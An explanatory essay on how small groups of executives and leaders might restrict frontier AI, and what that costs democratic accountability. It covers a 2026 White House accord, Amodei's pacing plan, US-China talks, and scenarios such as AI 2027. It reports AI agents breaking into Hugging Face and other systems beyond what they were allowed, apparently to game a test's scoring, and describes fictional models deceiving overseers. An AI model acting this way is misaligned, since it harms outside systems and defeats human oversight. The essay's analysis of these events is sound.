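# Elite Bargains to Restrict AI Development and Their Cost to Democratic Accountability

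## What is an elite bargain over AI, and what is democratic accountability?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at the White House. The executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, promised internal controls and outside audits for their companies' most capable systems. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

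In an elite bargain, a small number of actors with unusual power, such as company heads, heads of government and major investors, settle a public matter largely among themselves. A bargain to restrict AI would slow, cap or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters think a deal among a few people may be the only way to restrain development fast enough. Critics see such a deal as a cartel or a seizure of power. Much of their disagreement is about democratic accountability, which is the public's ability, directly or through representatives, to authorise those who decide, see what they do, sanction them and reverse the decision.

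### What counts as an elite bargain

The idea of an elite bargain comes from political science, mostly from the study of how dictatorships end. In *Tentative Conclusions about Uncertain Democracies* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter described pacts in which rival leaders rewrite the rules for exercising power. Each side signs because the pact offers "mutual guarantees for the vital interests of those entering into it" (quoted in Encarnación 2003, *The Legacy of Transitions*). In Spain in the 1970s, for example, the Communists accepted a monarchy while reformers from Franco's regime legalised political parties and trade unions.

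A political pact is an elite bargain in which rival political leaders guarantee one another's vital interests, often by excluding others. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought pacts were desirable where possible because they made a workable democracy more likely. They also warned that pacts "seek to limit accountability to wider publics".

Burton and Higley (1987) wrote more favorably about a related event in *Elite Settlements*. An elite settlement is a broad compromise among previously warring factions. It produces political stability, which Burton and Higley regarded as a precondition for representative democracy. One of their four cases is Venezuela in 1958, a country that critics of pacts cite for shutting outsiders out of politics.

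These concepts apply only partly to AI. A company's vital interest is that no rival overtakes it while it holds back, and a government has the same worry about other states. An agreement in which each party stops on condition that the others stop would therefore look much like a political pact. The White House accord is looser. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no signatory gives up anything in exchange for a rival's restraint.

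A single company that delays its own model has not struck a bargain, since it has no counterparty. A law that lobbyists drafted is not an elite bargain either if a legislature debated and voted on it. Elite bargains are often secret, but they don't have to be. Trump posted the accord on his social media site the same day, and it is still an elite bargain because of who settled its terms.

Bargains over AI come in three kinds, depending on the parties:

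- Company with company. Rival developers agree among themselves to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for leading firms to do so, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The people who make such a deal answer to directors and shareholders, and they may run into competition law.
- Company with government. The White House accord is one. An elected president brings some public authority to the table, though he can sign a voluntary text without asking the legislature.
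- Government with government. States agree to restrict what anyone in their territory may build, for instance by a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a treaty starts as a deal between a few leaders. It becomes less of an elite bargain if parliaments debate it properly and are free to refuse it.

Real arrangements could mix these. Companies might agree on a limit and ask a government to enforce it, or two governments might agree on a limit and impose it on their companies.

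### What a bargain could restrict

The most discussed target is compute: the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation those machines do. A common rule of thumb puts the calculation in a training run at about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs roughly

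6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

A cap would limit that number. It is appealing because large data centres are physical and use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders have some hope of finding and counting them. But engineers keep learning to get more ability out of the same amount of calculation, so a cap that binds this year may not bind in three years unless somebody has the authority to lower it. A limit on training alone also misses the calculation a finished model does while working through a problem.

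The parties could instead restrict the use of AI to do AI research. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and some people fear that each generation will speed up the next until humans can no longer follow the progress. This restriction would limit the speed of development more than the size of any one model. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, because the work happens on a company's own machines and it is hard to say where an engineer using a good coding assistant ends and an automated researcher begins.

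A third possible target is release. Companies might agree not to sell models above some level of ability. Cheating would be obvious, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. But companies could still build these models and use them in-house, so a ban on release alone would leave the strongest systems in the hands of the firms that made them.

Finally, a bargain could set rules on who may use a model, for example by limiting access to vetted security firms or government agencies. Such rules visibly distribute power, since someone has to decide who gets access.

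The parties can set any of these limits loosely or tightly. Pacing means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier development.

### Why so few people could do it

Six executives and a president could slow frontier AI down, which they could not do in most industries, because it needs enormous sums of money and equipment that very few firms can make. The executives who met Trump run companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The leaders of five developers made the commitment, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described them after the signing as the leaders of "every major American lab" in a post that The Western Journal reproduced.

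The supply chain gets narrower further up. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these firms has leverage over every developer that depends on its products. The United States has begun to organise friendly states around this chain. In 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a grouping intended to unite the countries that are home to the most advanced technology companies (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). The declared aim is to secure supply and speed up growth, not to restrain AI development, but states that can jointly guarantee a supply of chips could presumably also withhold it.

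Few companies would need to agree, but the accord still does not include all of them. All six signatories are American, so no Chinese developer has even a moral obligation to follow it. The heads of Microsoft and of AMD, Nvidia's competitor, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A deal that covered everyone capable of building a frontier model would need the agreement of at least two governments that distrust each other.

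### What accountability requires

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People often use "accountable" in the first sense, as praise that means roughly "responsible" or "open." In the second sense, accountability is an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account. The difference matters for AI companies because a firm can be candid and conscientious even when nobody outside it can call it to account.

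In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. Suppose a government programme fails. The minister must explain and justify what happened to a parliamentary committee. Its members question the minister, dispute the explanation and reach a judgement. The minister may then face consequences, such as a forced resignation or a ruined reputation.

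Scholars disagree about whether reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who say the actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. A penalty doesn't have to follow in every case, and a body other than the forum can impose it. An ombudsman, for instance, usually has no power to punish, but a parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings.

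Bovens's definition excludes some practices that resemble accountability, including transparency and consultation. Publishing documents helps a forum do its work, but no particular forum has to read them or respond. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision is made, while accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards.

Bovens's definition also covers accountability that isn't democratic. The obligation to report can be self-imposed, as in his example of voluntary audits. An AI company that submits to an outside auditor, and whose directors can dismiss its managers over what the auditor finds, may well be accountable to those directors without the public having any part in it. Democratic accountability must ultimately be to citizens. Schmitter and Karl, in *What Democracy is*, include this in their definition of modern democracy, in which citizens hold rulers accountable for their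 public actions, working indirectly through elected representatives. Bovens describes this as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who in parliamentary systems delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials. Each is accountable to those who delegated the power.

### Four tests

Four questions follow, and they apply to any decision about AI, whoever makes it.

- Who authorised the decision? This one comes from the chain of delegation, since Bovens's own definition looks only at what happens afterwards. The deciders should be able to trace their authority over the matter back to the public.
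- Who can see it? A forum cannot question conduct it does not know about. Seeing covers the terms of a deal, the reasons for it and whether the parties are keeping to it.
- Who can sanction the deciders? Joint decisions make this harder. Bovens writes of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. He had large public organisations in mind, but parties to a bargain can point at one another just as easily.
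- Who can reverse it? Among the consequences Bovens lists is a forum's power to block or amend what the actor decided. Reversal deserves a test of its own because voters may throw out a leader and find that the leader's deal still stands.

An ordinary act of the US Congress, such as a car safety law, shows how the tests work. Voters elect the members who pass it, and the constitution gives Congress the power to legislate. The text is public, and the recorded votes usually are too, but much of the negotiation over the wording is private. Voters can remove a House member within two years but may have to wait up to six to remove a senator. A later Congress can amend or repeal the law, and courts can strike it down if it breaches the constitution. In practice, repeal may take decades because it normally needs both chambers and the president's signature.

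The statute therefore passes all four tests, though none perfectly. An elite bargain should meet the same standard. Comparing it with an ideal democracy isn't useful, because everything fails that comparison.

The answers also come in degrees, which matters most for authorisation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for how much power an authority that would otherwise decide alone has handed to a democratic process. At level 0 the authority keeps all formal power. At level 1 it asks for the public's advice but is free to ignore it. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it under rules fixed in advance, and at level 3 there is no veto. Level 4 hands over the power to start such processes, and level 5 the power to redesign them. Anthropic once had a roughly representative sample of Americans propose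 and rate principles for an AI model to follow. Ovadya and colleagues say this process informed the company's work, which is the role that defines level 1. Company heads who strike a bargain and hold a public consultation about it would also be at level 1.

### Whether to restrict AI, and who may decide

People arguing about these bargains often conflate whether anyone should restrict AI development with who has the right to decide. Someone can want strict limits but find it intolerable for six executives to set them, or believe the decision belongs to elected legislatures and hope they vote for no limits.

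Reactions to the White House accord differed on whether to restrict AI and who should decide. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. A handful of people had decided against restriction. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wants restriction through law. He told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei, who signed the accord, called the risks "very real" and said the mechanism for dealing with them was still under discussion.

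The question of democratic accountability remains even without a bargain. Each company still decides for itself what to build, with no more authorisation from the public than a deal would have. Unrestricted development also affects democracy. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, write that AI could threaten democracy's foundations by reducing human accountability and by shifting wealth and power in ways that undermine equality.

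The two questions affect each other. Ovadya and colleagues list three common justifications for democracy, which are that it makes the use of power legitimate, respects people's moral equality, and can reach better decisions than a few people would. If the third is right, who decides will affect what is decided. For example, companies that write their own cap have a motive to set it where it hurts newcomers more than themselves. On the other hand, people who believe that unrestrained development could kill most people, or permanently strip them of power, will say that a right to be consulted is worth little to those who don't survive to use it. That is a strong reason to act quickly, but it doesn't settle which few people should be trusted to act.

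## What did AI companies and governments agree in 2026?

The White House accord came at the end of a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers and several leading developers said publicly that the industry should slow down. It followed other arrangements made earlier that year. Most of what companies and governments agreed in 2026 concerns who may inspect AI models, with very little about how fast anyone builds them.

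### Early access for the government

On 5 May the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements between several leading developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. The developers would let CAISI see new frontier models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

Trump turned this into a general offer on 2 June, when he signed an executive order creating a voluntary pre-release review for the most capable models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the order a full circle, because on his first day back in office Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order, which placed requirements on developers. The industry had some say in the new order. EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried that it would hurt innovation.

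A developer that dislikes the review can skip it. Still, these were the year's first arrangements to involve an outsider before a product went on sale, and the events of July made that early involvement look much more important.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

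METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they did so more to learn how the test's scoring system worked than to steal the answers.

The victim publicly disclosed the incident four days before OpenAI worked out that its own test was responsible. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so people could now argue for outside monitoring of the tests without doubting OpenAI's honesty.

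Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. The total seems uncertain. Nautilus, citing Axios, reports that thousands of incidents are under investigation, while Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes a figure of tens of thousands for Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

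On 28 July, employees of the AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei used about six weeks later. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nautilus credits the post with setting off the burst of public alarm that came just before Amodei's essay.

### Amodei's three steps

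In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said two things had convinced him: the attack on Hugging Face, and drastically faster progress in AI since roughly the summer, because developers were using AI to help build its successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving like those in the attack could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

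In his version of pacing, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. He reasoned that researchers could learn a lot about how to build AI well from current models, but haven't had time to study them properly.

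The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
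3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be considerably harder.

The first step supports the second. Suppose two rivals agree to spend three months on safety tests between major training runs. Each has good reason to suspect that the other has secretly started the next run early, and neither will let a competitor inspect its data centre. An evaluator already working inside each company could confirm that both are waiting. The Indian Express quotes Amodei making the same argument, that voluntary standard-setting will go better if permanent evaluators can verify what companies do.

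Only the second and third steps would slow anything down, and Anthropic can't take either alone. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, mainly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Nautilus reports that he thought regulating every frontier company in the United States would be most effective, with compulsory transparency, third-party audits and a formal role for embedded evaluators. He wanted companies to act voluntarily in the meantime because laws take a long time to pass.

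Amodei also attached a condition to the international step, insisting that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and wanted better protection against the theft of models. He was therefore proposing to cooperate with the Chinese government while restricting its supplies. A country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk, but this approach gives China little reason to welcome the offer.

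Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed that a handful of unconstrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objected to Amodei making the case, because Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf thinks the sensible response to his essay is to stop entrusting him with so much power.

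### What Altman and Musk signed up to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

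This fell far short of an agreement among the heads of rival developers, though it sounded like one. Altman adopted the first step and endorsed the general idea behind the others. Musk committed to nothing specific (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could choose not to release what they had developed (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

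With his addition, Musk withdrew most of his endorsement. Amodei worries about models escaping control while companies are still training and testing them, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened. Withholding a finished model from release doesn't address that risk.

By mid-September, two companies had promised to give evaluators access, but no company had promised a rival that it would delay training its next model.

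### The dialogue with China

Amodei's third step depends on the US and Chinese governments, and neither liked the essay. Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep China out of global AI governance.

Within two weeks, the two governments nonetheless announced talks. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States said the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November.

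The governments described the talks differently. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, and its own statement on 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters and The Express Tribune.

Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that most of them say doesn't exist yet, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same and to propose an official definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If the two countries ever agreed to limit super intelligence, the limit would cover nearly the whole industry under Trump's definition but almost nothing under the researchers'.

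A channel for communicating about incidents could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, the Chinese government would want to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't limit what AI either country builds.

### The White House accord, provision by provision

Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch on 29 September, two days after a private dinner with Amodei. The accord came out of a meeting of nearly two hours, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

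"White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" opens with the principle that each company is responsible for its own technology, then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is internal control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear reference to the summer's incidents.

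Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed models doing more or less what that last requirement forbids. Read literally, it would mean that a company that can't rule out a repeat has to stop the training run or the test until it can. This is the closest the accord comes to a limit on development. But the text includes no instruction to stop, only a request that the company promptly identify and resolve any issues, which it can do while the next run is under way.

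Under the second layer, each company should have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems the team finds. Everyone involved, including the checkers, works for the company. Large banks do something similar, with one group managing a risk and another checking on that group.

Under the third layer, each company should work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That wording narrows the job considerably. If a company set its alarm to go off only when a model attacked more than ten outside computers, the auditor could establish that the alarm works perfectly, but the accord doesn't task the auditor with judging whether ten is a sensible number.

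Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against standards the company didn't write. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a common method of testing, as Business Standard notes.

The third layer is also weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks earlier. In an interview for WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described it as putting an independent evaluator inside each company. The third layer's wording doesn't require this. An outside firm that visited once a year and read the documents it was given would arguably satisfy it, whereas an embedded evaluator has standing access to the training itself.

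The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure someone acts on them. The reports don't have to go to anyone outside the company, so the public may never learn what an auditor found.

Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the four layers, each company polices itself. The only joint activity the signatories promise, near the end of the document, is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

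### "Should" and "will"

The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls this language conspicuously noncommittal. The article was written by someone who worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates security agreements with companies involved in foreign investment deals. It says a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the word "will" only when they undertake to hold meetings.

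The accord's four layers read as advice, but it also contains something like a promise to carry them out. At the end, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes the line in full.

By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord falls well short. It imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance, and sets up no government certification, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The government also had less leverage over the executives at the White House, who weren't waiting for permission to do anything, than it has over a company that signs a CFIUS agreement to complete a deal the government could otherwise block.

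The accord may still have some indirect legal force. Mehta told WBOI that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, can act against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and that it can treat a company's broken public commitment as deception. He called this the main enforcement mechanism he knew of.

This would work better for some breaches than for others. If a signatory never hired an outside auditor, the FTC could point to that failure and to the line about being committed. If the signatory hired a friendly auditor and gave it very little to look at, the case would be much harder, since the text doesn't define "independent" or "robust". The FTC would also have to want to bring a case against companies whose promise the president had signed himself. Private lawsuits may be quicker. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging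 Face attack on the day of the signing, and didn't need the accord to do so.

### Toothless, or a start?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave the harshest reading. He wrote that, between the lines, the signatories were agreeing not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice, and were asking to be trusted. Marcus also noticed that pacing had been dropped. Seventeen days after his essay, Amodei signed a text on frontier AI that doesn't mention slowing down, as did Musk and OpenAI's president.

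Nautilus reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies may define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequences if they fall short. It also reports that Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that the accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and offers no way to measure either. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

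These three objections fit the text closely. Marcus's claim about regulation needs qualifying, because the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and nothing in the accord commits them to oppose a law. His claim is stronger if it is about politics. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules as concern rose, weeks before the November elections. Some members of Congress had already introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, wanted voluntary commitments instead, according to Common Dreams. A voluntary accord gives someone in his position a reason to say that the problem is being dealt with.

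The accord's defenders don't claim that it solves much. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. It does look like progress compared with the administration's earlier position. Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. His adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted the groups best placed to do them because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland considers the endorsement of outside evaluators a real shift, which is probably right.

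The National Law Review makes the best case for the framework's substance. It argues that managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work, a principle that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already accept. It adds that detailed technical rules for AI could soon be obsolete, while a duty to submit to independent checks would survive changes in the technology. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

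The people who signed or promoted the accord wanted different things to follow it. Sacks presented it as complete and, Basu reports, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Mehta thought legislation might follow one day but that nobody was contemplating it in the near future. According to Hindustan Times, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

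The accord also resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden's administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, which were more detailed, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Voluntary commitments can lead to law, but the 2023 commitments were followed three years later by a shorter voluntary list under another president.

### After the accord

In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted any effective law to contain at least five central elements and opposed broad pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

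The emphasis had moved from what companies might agree among themselves to what a legislature should require of them. This brought Amodei closer to critics such as Karpf, at least on who should set the rules. It didn't satisfy people who think the danger is greater than Amodei does. Anthropic's strategy is to show by example that responsible practices are possible, so that rivals copy them. thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages everyone else to race too. He also argues that even its best practices are woefully inadequate.

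The embedded-evaluator pledges are still the most concrete offer developers have made since the break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI made them separately, so each can withdraw without breaking an agreement with the other. An evaluator with employee-like access would learn things that no outsider knew in July. It is hard to say how independent evaluators can be while working inside the company. The pledges also give them no power to slow training if they report that it is going too fast.

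None of the arrangements that companies and governments adopted limits the development of frontier AI. They allow inspection, recommend internal controls or set up discussions. The accord was arguably less restrictive than OpenAI's own decision, announced the same week, not to release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. That decision restricted only the model's release, not its development. For comparison, the table includes Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing, which would limit development.

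| Arrangement | Parties | What it restricts | Binding? | Who was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreements (5 May) | CAISI and several leading developers | Nothing; the government sees models before release | No | The agency and the developers |
| Executive order on pre-release review (2 June) | The president, with developers free to take part | Nothing; it offers a review | Not on developers | White House officials and industry, who raised concerns about an earlier draft |
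| Embedded-evaluator pledges (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Nothing directly; outsiders can watch training and safety practices | No | Each company decided for itself |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (25 September) | The US and Chinese governments | Nothing | It sets no limit to enforce | The two governments |
| White House accord (29 September) | Trump and six technology executives | Nothing directly; it recommends controls and audits | No, though the FTC might act on a broken promise | Nearly two dozen executives and senior officials, with no vote in Congress |
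| Coordinated pacing (Amodei's proposal, 12 September) | Frontier companies in democratic countries, and later governments | The rate of frontier development | Proposal only | Published as an essay |

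## What larger bargains have been proposed, and who would decide under them?

Researchers outside government have designed larger bargains, which would limit frontier development itself. In most of these designs, the United States and China agree to slow or stop development and then get everyone else to comply. Some are detailed enough to show who would make the decisions, usually a very small group.

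Some of these proposals are forecasts and others are recommendations, which makes them easy to misread. AI 2027 is a forecast in the form of a story, and it doesn't endorse the events it describes. AI 2040: Plan A, by the same organisation, is also a story, but it describes what its writers want to happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft agreement that it would like states to sign. Superintelligence Strategy describes a stand-off that it argues already exists and recommends ways to keep it stable.

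### A committee of executives and officials

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It splits into two endings in late 2027, when OpenBrain finds signs that its strongest model, Agent-4, is deceiving the people in charge of it. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 its AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the Oversight Committee that supervises OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down.

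Public pressure and the members' own fear of losing control help bring about that vote, but the public has no say in what the slowdown involves. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 share their memories, catches them contradicting one another, and shuts the model down. It then trains a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and its replacement only 20-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

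The president wins the lead back through a deal with the heads of the other American developers. He uses the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to shut down the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The five companies' leaders could have fought this in court, but they cooperate because they get places in the merged project. This is almost a textbook political pact, since each leader gives up a company and keeps a share of the power.

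The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and whose orders it follows. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so that none of them can secretly use it to plot against the rest. In Bovens's terms, the members are accountable to each other but to nobody outside the committee.

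By the 2028 election, much depends on the Committee's goodwill. Its members control what could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and most of them don't support the opposition candidate. They give both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle. At town halls, voters ask the vice president who controls the AIs, and he refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent says Congress should control the AI, and he replies that Congress would be too slow. Most of the public accepts this, and he wins.

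The deal with China comes late and restricts little. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared research project and an international regulator, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the available monitoring. Two months later the president decides to race, and by April OpenBrain has superintelligence. The two countries' AIs negotiate the treaty, which comes in July 2028. Both sides replace their chips with new ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. This limits which AIs anyone can run, but not how capable they are. The Chinese AI has also secretly betrayed its own government, which believes it has signed an ordinary peace treaty.

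*AI 2027* states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote compares the Oversight Committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can shape future generations however they please. A note added in November 2025 explains that the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

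A story can't show that events would go this way, but the writers tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people, so it is at least a considered guess. It is telling that they were trying to predict a slowdown rather than design a good one, and ended up with ten to twenty people in charge and an electorate that doesn't know their names.

### Plan A, step by step

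The same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026 and introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario the American and Chinese governments act in time, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

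Even this recommendation contains forecasts. The writers assume that the US government acts in its own and the world's best interests, but they try to predict how China would really behave. Their forecast of China is therefore some evidence about whether the plan might work, while their account of the United States only describes what they would like an American president to do.

Under the plan, each government first publicly declares its AI chips and data centres. The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new chips and move both new and existing chips into secure data centres that both can audit. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the earlier scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. He thinks controlling the supply would be easy because very few companies, such as Nvidia in the United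 States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips.

Next, the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Developers may still use their chips for inference, which means running existing models, so a hospital could keep using its AI system. The halt gives governments time to negotiate permanent rules.

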